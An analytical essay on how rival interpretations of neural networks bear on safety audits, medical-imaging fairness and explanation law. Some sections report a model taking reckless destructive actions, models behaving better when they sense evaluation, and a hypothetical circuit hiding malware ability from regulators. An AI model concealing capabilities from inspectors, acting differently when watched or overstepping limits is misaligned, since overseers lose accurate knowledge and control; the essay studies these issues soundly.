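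Suppose that an engineer wants to remove this shortcut. She finds a neuron whose most-activating scans all show drains, reads it as a drain detector, and ablates it. She expects the network to get worse on treated patients and stay the same on untreated ones. But the neuron might detect any thin bright line near the chest wall. The edge of a collapsed lung can also look like that. In another invented example, the results are:

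| Patients with a collapsed lung | Found before the edit | Found after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 with a drain | 285 | 240 |
| 100 without a drain | 75 | 40 |

The edit has harmed the patients it was meant to help, as anyone who held the "thin line" reading would have predicted. The engineer could have found this out in advance by recording the neuron's activation on the 100 scans without drains.

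Something similar happened when researchers edited a layer of a language model to change where it places the Eiffel Tower. Chalmers reports that the edited model's answers place the tower in Rome and advise people to fly there to see it. If the layer had stored the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the edit should work in both directions. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". We would expect this failure under a rival interpretation, in which the layer links the words "Eiffel Tower" to the name of a city.

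### Logging a system's beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious use of internal readings, which he calls thought logging. A second system would use facts about an AI system's computations, and perhaps its surroundings, to keep a running list of what the AI system believes and wants. In his simplest example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then the judgement, with probability 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, and finally the goal of making that move.

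Chalmers thinks that a list of active concepts is not enough for safety. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also matters whether the system wants something to happen or merely expects it. He treats thought logging as a long-term project. A complete log may be impossible, since anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, so researchers would have to select the beliefs that matter. Current methods also mostly check for propositions that researchers chose beforehand.

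*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises an older difficulty. Davidson's followers hold that a system's beliefs and goals are whatever best makes sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If so, several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may fit equally well. There might then be no unique log to recover, and the log's contents would depend on its designers' choices.

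The abstract gives no example, but one could be an AI agent deciding whether to delete a file that may be the user's only copy. The agent deletes the file if the average value of doing so is above zero.

| | Chance that it is the only copy | Value of deleting the only copy | Value of deleting a spare copy | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log 1 | 0.5 | −4 | +9 | +2.5 |
| Log 2 | 0.1 | −20 | +5 | +2.5 |

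According to log 1, the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is destroying the user's only copy, and it hardly minds. According to log 2, it thinks this unlikely and would mind a great deal. Both logs predict that it deletes the file. They can also agree about every other choice. If *p*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s* in one log and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of action *a* in that situation, a rival log can use any other non-zero probabilities *q*(*s*), as long as it changes the values to

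*u*′(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)

Multiplying by *q*(*s*) gives back *u*(*a*, *s*) × *p*(*s*), so every average stays the same. The logs still predict the same choices after the agent learns something new, provided the strength of the new evidence for each situation is the same across the logs.

The difference would matter to a safety team whose monitor raises an alarm whenever an agent acts despite believing there is at least a 30% chance of serious harm. The monitor would raise an alarm for log 1 but not for log 2.

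This example uses only the agent's choices, but Chalmers would also let the interpreter use facts about weights, activations and training history. He concedes that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies", and notes that philosophers increasingly combine use with information. If some activation in the agent rises and falls with how often files are the only copy, that favours the log whose probabilities match it. The abstract concludes that researchers must either give up the Davidsonian approach or justify stricter constraints, and Chalmers's proposal already allows the first option. The objection still shows that a log's entries depend on a theory of content as well as on measurements, so a safety team that uses the log should know which theory it relies on.

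### Internal readings as safety evidence

Chalmers says nobody yet has a broad and reliable way to do this. But developers already cite narrower readings in their system cards, which are their reports on tests of a new model.

Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, a large language model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. It adds that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". An internal state active during such an action could represent the model's own action as wrong, the topic of rule-breaking, or the fact that the user would object. If the state represents the model's own action as wrong, the model may need different training. If it represents only the topic, the model may need clearer instructions. Researchers could test these readings, for instance by checking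 whether the state is just as active when the model reads about someone else's misconduct. The card's summary gives only the "aware" reading, so readers can't tell from it which rivals Anthropic ruled out.

Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to study an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an online summary of the model's system card, lists some of the feature labels, including "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, an automated system used features for concepts such as deception and distress to monitor samples of transcripts from the model's training. If a label only determines which transcripts get a closer look, a wrong label wastes some time and lets some bad transcripts through. Treating the number of activations as a measure of how often the model deceives would be a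 more serious mistake.

Interventions provide stronger evidence. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an experiment in which Anthropic inhibited the model's internal representations of "evaluation awareness", its recognition that it is being tested. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the finding that this modestly increased certain kinds of bad behaviour, and takes this to mean that the model behaves better when it thinks it is being evaluated. But those representations might also carry a more general caution, or any disturbance of that size might make the model behave slightly worse. Researchers could test the first possibility in situations where the model has reason to be careful but no reason to suspect a test, and the second by disturbing random directions by the same amount.

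Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a more guarded claim, that the model's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage". This claim is about what information the representations carry, so it would be true whether they stand for "I am being tested" or "this conversation looks artificial". The card adds that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest.

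Rival interpretations also remain possible with a newer method that seems to avoid labels by having a model describe its own activations. In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, one network turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training scores the pair on how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. This score can't identify a single correct description, for the same reason that permuting the three dogs' names left every sentence's truth value unchanged. If the first network always swapped "honest" and "deceptive", and the second had learned the same code, the score would be just as high. Such a thorough swap is unlikely, because both networks start as copies of the model they describe, and Anthropic reports that the descriptions become more informative during training. Smaller errors, such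 as writing "a test" for "an artificial-looking conversation", are harder to rule out with this score.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the card thorough and honest about its limits but argues that some of its conclusions are more confident than its methods justify. For example, the AI systems judging a new model are mostly from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to a network that describes the activations of the model it was copied from.

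### Choosing without a settled reading

The most direct remedy is to test a network on inputs where rival interpretations disagree. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a system that alters real chest X-rays to produce versions of the same scan that differ in a chosen finding. Its tests suggest that some leading networks use one disease as a clue to another. Adding the altered scans to the training data reduced this reliance and improved detection, including on two outside datasets. This fix didn't require knowing which neuron carried the clue. But altered images may contain traces of the editing software, and a network could respond to those.

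A hospital can also rely on behaviour and leave the insides alone. Chapagai and colleagues compared the two approaches. They made heatmaps showing which parts of each X-ray contributed to a network's answer, and measured how far each heatmap was concentrated on the chest:

*E* = (share of the heatmap inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

In these tests, the network's confidence was a more useful guide than *E* to whether its positive findings were correct, even though a high *E* makes it look as though the network used the right part of the image. In Hanoi, 56.6% of one network's positive findings were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced that figure to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest *E* reduced it only to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by *E* slightly increased the share of wrong findings. Heatmaps are a crude kind of interpretation,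 so these results don't discredit better ones.

Behavioural tests also provide limited evidence. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 clean tests, that is 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the system behaves the same way in both, which is doubtful if the model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. This is a good reason to examine such a model's internal states, even though several interpretations of them may fit equally well.

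Developers cannot realistically report every admissible reading. Méloux and colleagues found about 45,500 for a network that computes XOR. A developer can instead group the readings by the choice they support and report one from each group, along with the smallest test that would distinguish between them. For hospital B, two readings and ten scans would be enough.

A safety certificate can also make a claim that anyone can check and that holds under every interpretation of the neurons, such as "Covering the left-or-right marker changes fewer than 1 answer in 1,000." But this doesn't establish that the network ignores which hospital a scan came from, which is what a buyer would like to know. Zech and colleagues could identify the NIH from most regions of a scan.

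## Ethical problems that rival interpretations leave open

A hospital can answer most of its practical questions about a network by testing its behaviour, but moral judgements often depend on more than behaviour. A bank clerk who refuses a loan because she misread a payslip has made a mistake. If she refuses it because she dislikes the applicant's ethnic group, she has wronged him in a further way, even though he is refused the loan in both cases. If judgements about AI systems work the same way, rival interpretations could matter morally even when they predict exactly the same behaviour.

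### From contents to moral judgements

The worry can be set out as an argument:

1. Some moral judgements about a system depend on what it represents or aims at.
2. Admissible interpretations of the system differ about this.
3. No fact settles which of them is right.
4. So those judgements have no basis in the system.

Chalmers supports the first premise by comparing a hypothetical AI system that believes members of some group are often denied loans with one that has this as a goal. Most people would judge the two systems differently.

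The second premise needs a case in which the behaviour is the same under both interpretations. Suppose an AI system decides on loans that earn the lender 10 if the borrower repays and cost it 50 if he defaults. If *p* is the risk of default, a loan is worth 10 − 60*p* on average. For most applicants, the system lends whenever this is above zero, but it is stricter with members of one group. On the "belief" reading, it estimates their risk as 0.1 higher than their records suggest. On the "aim" reading, it estimates their risk correctly but counts each loan to them as an extra cost of 6.

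| Reading | Value of lending to a member of the group |
|---|---|
| Belief | 10 − 60(*p* + 0.1) = 4 − 60*p* |
| Aim | 10 − 60*p* − 6 = 4 − 60*p* |

The readings agree about every applicant. A researcher could try to tell them apart by halving the loan, which halves the extra cost on the belief reading but leaves it at 6 on the aim reading. If the system's aversion grows with the size of the loan, however, the readings agree again.

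The third premise is easier to attack, because there are facts about the system besides its decisions. If one internal state tracks repayment rates and the penalty for the group passes through it, that would favour the belief reading. But in a very simple network the penalty might be a single weight of −6 on group membership, and nothing inside the network would show whether it represents risk or dislike. The weight's origin might still matter. If the engineers trained the network on repayment records, the weight probably reflects something in those records. If they trained it to copy earlier loan officers, it reflects whatever influenced the officers, which may have been prejudice. Someone who thinks that content depends only on use will consider this history irrelevant and accept the third premise in this case.

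Even then, the conclusion holds only for judgements that vary between the readings. The judgement that the system is prejudiced may have no basis in the system, but it is true on both readings that the system refuses members of the group whom it would accept if they belonged to another group.

That second judgement is enough for most purposes, so one might reply that moral judgement can rest on outcomes instead of contents. A regulator can ban the system and a court can compensate the applicants without deciding between belief and aim. People's reasons also matter to us partly because they help us predict what they will do next. We expect the clerk who misread the payslip to apologise and the prejudiced clerk to do it again. If two readings of a system predict the same behaviour in all circumstances, this motive for caring about its reasons disappears.

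The reply doesn't cover judgements such as blame, which seem to depend on the reasons themselves. But it's doubtful that such judgements apply to a loan system. Chalmers allows that even a thermostat has a goal in a thin sense, but nobody blames a thermostat. The first premise is therefore more secure for systems to which blame could apply than for a simple classifier. The people who build and use a classifier can certainly be to blame, but their reasons don't depend on what its neurons stand for.

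### Race in medical images

Rules against discrimination often forbid people to use certain facts, and such rules are hard to apply to a network if nobody can say which facts it uses. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone, which radiologists generally assume people can't do. They used three collections of chest X-rays from about 209,000 patients, and smaller collections of CT scans, mammograms and other X-rays.

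The networks' AUC on chest X-rays was between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on a different collection. This counts against the explanation that they were recognising hospitals or scanners, as the pneumonia networks did. The researchers also tested whether known differences between groups could account for the result:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
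|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | above 0.95 |
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Diagnoses | at most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | about 0.65 |

Damaging the images didn't isolate the clue either. Networks usually did almost as well with one ninth of an X-ray as with the whole image. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists couldn't tell they were X-rays. But a network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease had an AUC of only 0.75, so differences in disease may explain more than the table suggests.

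These networks were trained to detect race, whereas a hospital would use one trained to detect disease. In the study's preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the researchers trained a network to detect disease, then trained a probe on its last hidden layer to predict race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) used the same method on networks for several chest conditions and for eye and skin disease, and found that they also carried information about age, race and sex.

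The result may not hold for every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of race were less accurate, carried over poorly to another institution, and seemed to rely on known differences between the groups.

Gichoya and colleagues write that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. Their experiments show that the information is available but don't test whether models use it this way, and they acknowledge that they established no new disparities. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, say that it remains unclear how to establish whether a network uses such information.

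### Available, used and harmful

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure use separately. They took the final activations of six image models on X-rays from about 60,000 patients and trained simple classifiers on them to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They then subtracted the part of the activations that a linear formula could predict from the patient's race, retrained the classifiers, and measured the loss:

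dependence = AUC with the original activations − AUC with race subtracted

They did the same for 23 other characteristics. The table gives averages across the six models.

| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the activations | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

So the models carried much information about race, and the classifiers hardly depended on it. But the subtraction removed only the information that a linear formula could find, and a more flexible network could still recover race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91. The models' weights also stayed fixed, whereas developers often train such models further before hospitals use them. Kim and colleagues add that even a large dependence wouldn't show that a model relies on the characteristic "as such" rather than on image features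 correlated with it.

It is unclear when a diagnostic network counts as using race rather than a correlate of race. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social construct that combines how others see a person with how that person identifies. An X-ray can't show that directly, so a network can reach race only through something else in the image. Changing the patient's race while keeping the image the same would never change the network's answer, because the network receives only the image. If using race required the answer to change in this case, no image network could ever use race, however badly it treated Black patients.

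Training history gives a better standard. In an invented example, a network can detect a pattern, K, that is more common in X-rays of Black patients, and nothing else in the image helps it to predict a certain illness. Two hospitals each have records of 2,000 patients:

| Patients | Number | Recorded as ill at hospital 1 | Recorded as ill at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, with K | 900 | 11% | 10% |
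| White, with K | 100 | 11% | 20% |
| Black, without K | 100 | 19% | 10% |
| White, without K | 900 | 19% | 20% |

At hospital 1, the rate depends on K, and race makes no further difference. At hospital 2 it depends on race, and K makes no further difference. But the network sees only K, and at hospital 2 the rate among patients with K is

(900 × 10% + 100 × 20%) / 1,000 = 11%

The rate among those without K is 19%, again the same as at hospital 1. A network trained at either hospital therefore learns to predict a risk of 11% for patients with K and 19% for everyone else, and the two networks could have identical weights.

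If an internal state's content depends on its function, the state that detects K plausibly stands for K in the first network and for race in the second, because K was useful at hospital 2 only as a sign of race. If content depends on use alone, the state stands for the same thing in both networks. Someone who accepts the function-based theory can find out from the training records whether a network uses race, while someone who accepts the use-based theory may have to say that there is no fact about whether either network does.

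### Judging by reasons or by effects

A rule against discrimination can be about why a system treats people differently or about what happens to them. If the function-based theory is right, hospital 2's network violates a rule about reasons and hospital 1's does not, even though both networks give every patient the same answer.

To apply a rule about effects, we need to know who is really ill. Suppose that at hospital 2 the true rate is 20% in both groups, and doctors have missed half of the cases among Black patients. The network predicts an average risk of 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 19% = 11.8% for Black patients and 18.2% for White patients, so it repeats much of the doctors' mistake. At hospital 1, if the records are accurate, the same predictions are correct. The rule about effects therefore gives the same two verdicts without any theory of content. But an auditor who relied on hospital 2's records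 would miss the problem. Those records show a rate of 10% for Black patients, so the network would appear to overestimate their risk.

The two kinds of rule can also disagree. Kim and colleagues found that for a typical finding, the AUC was 0.069 higher for the racial group with the best results than for the group with the worst, far more than the 0.0015 that race contributed. Subtracting race from the activations reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070 across the six models, so an engineer who removed race, assuming that the models' use of it caused the gap, would barely have narrowed it. Subtracting two heart conditions instead widened the gap to 0.079.

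Anyone applying a rule about effects must still choose which measure to use and which groups to compare. Kim and colleagues found that the groups' AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.752 to 0.767, when averaged over all the findings, but when they set a cut-off for reporting a finding, the false-positive rates of different age and racial groups differed by 0.14 to 0.17. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) measured how often a model wrongly reported that an X-ray showed nothing abnormal, and found a difference of around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, which an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed.

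Still, people can argue about which measure is fairest without first agreeing on what a neuron represents, so a diagnostic network's effects are the better basis for deciding whether to use it. Gichoya and colleagues similarly recommend auditing performance by race, sex and age. They doubt that developers can make these networks "colorblind", because information about race is so hard to isolate. A legislature that wants to forbid the use of race even when it harms nobody will have to define "use", and could do so in terms of training records, as in the example of the two hospitals.

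### Who chooses the explanation

People affected by a decision often want to know the reasons for it, and the organisation that made it usually chooses which reasons to give. This creates opportunities for abuse even when nothing about the system is in doubt. Suppose a lender calculates a score by a simple rule and accepts anyone who reaches 35:

score = income in thousands + 5 × years at current address − 10 × late payments

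An applicant who earns 30,000, has lived at his address for a year and has one late payment on record scores 30 + 5 − 10 = 25. The lender could truthfully tell him any of these things:

- He would have got the loan if he earned 10,000 more.
- He would have got it after two more years at his address.
- He would have got it without the late payment.

If the late payment is an error in his record, only the third explanation would lead him to correct it. A lender that wanted to avoid complaints could always mention the address.

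These three explanations are compatible, so this isn't a case of indeterminacy. A lender that uses a neural network has more freedom to choose its explanation, because the rival explanations may conflict. *Explanation Multiplicity* found that different settings can produce circuits that aren't interchangeable, so a company could try many settings and publish the result that points to the least embarrassing factor. It could also tamper with the network's visualisations, as Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated. Asking a language model for its reasons is no safer. Chalmers cites results suggesting that the reasoning such models write out often contains false claims about why they gave an answer.

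An investigator can expose a false explanation of a company's decision, but if several conflicting explanations are equally good and no fact decides between them, the investigator cannot show that the company picked the wrong one. The investigator could still show that the company picked the one that suited it, for example by finding that it used different methods for different customers. A company can guard against this suspicion by choosing its method before it sees the results. It can also tell applicants about every change that would by itself have reversed the decision, and disclose any rival explanation that would give them different grounds for a complaint.

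### What European law requires

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary of its judgment in case C-203/22, concerns a mobile phone operator that refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitled the customer to meaningful information about the logic involved.

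The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which of his data it used and how. Sending him the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

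The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that fits the result but not the calculation. They don't seem to require an account of what each neuron represents. Rival interpretations that predict the same behaviour don't differ on which data went in or what result different data would have produced, so a company can usually meet the duty with statements that are true under all of them. The company would find it harder to answer a customer who asked whether the system had inferred his ethnicity from his address. And in the loan score example, a lender that tells the applicant about a change that would have altered the result can still choose which change to mention.

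Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to clear and meaningful explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, the organisation that uses the system must give these explanations, and the developer must supply the information it needs. The right applies even if a person made the final decision with the system's help, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made without human involvement. Article 86 is limited to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and excludes safety components of critical infrastructure. Diagnostic networks usually count as high-risk under a separate category, medical devices, so Article 86 would generally not help patients diagnosed with them.

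It is less clear when Article 86 applies. The guide gives 2 August 2026, the date in the original timetable, but the EU amended the Act in July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates concern the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so its date may not have changed. But Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, and Article 86 may have little to apply to until those rules take effect.

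### Three circuits that hide information

Williams and colleagues describe three hypothetical circuits in a language model. One detects when a regulator is inspecting the model and conceals harmful abilities, such as writing malware. Another withholds the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds a diagnosis from someone who reports sharp chest pain and difficulty breathing, and directs them to emergency care. A researcher could accurately describe each as "a circuit that hides information" and might flag all three as deceptive. Williams and colleagues think developers should remove the first and keep the other two, while making sure the third recognises emergencies accurately.

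The coarse description and the detailed ones can all be true together, so they aren't rivals, but the coarse one leaves out what matters morally. Williams and colleagues suggest asking how much the concealment harms someone's interests, whether that person has a right to the information, whether protecting them could justify withholding it, and what the two parties normally expect of each other. Most of the answers depend on facts about the people involved, which a researcher won't find by studying the circuit more closely.

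Interpretations that fit equally well can disagree about whether a model intends to deceive. Williams and colleagues cite the standard philosophical definition of deception, which is intentionally causing someone to form a false belief. Suppose a circuit stops a model from writing malware whenever a request looks like part of an official inspection. If the circuit does this to hide the ability from inspectors, the model is deceiving them. If it does this because malware would be inappropriate in an official setting, the model is merely overcautious. Further tests might distinguish the two interpretations, but if both predict the same output for every request, the model's outputs can't show which is right.

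One could define deception without intention, so that a system deceives people whenever it persistently gives answers they will predictably misunderstand. The circuit would then count as deceptive on both readings. Williams and colleagues point out that this definition has a drawback, because people who hope to detect deception from a model's internal states assume that deception depends partly on those states, and not just on the effect on users.

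The inspectors don't need to settle whether the model is misleading them. On both interpretations, they will underestimate what the model can do, which they have a right to know, so the developer should switch the circuit off during inspections or tell them about it. A developer who knows about this effect and keeps quiet has misled the inspectors, even if there is no fact about whether the model has.
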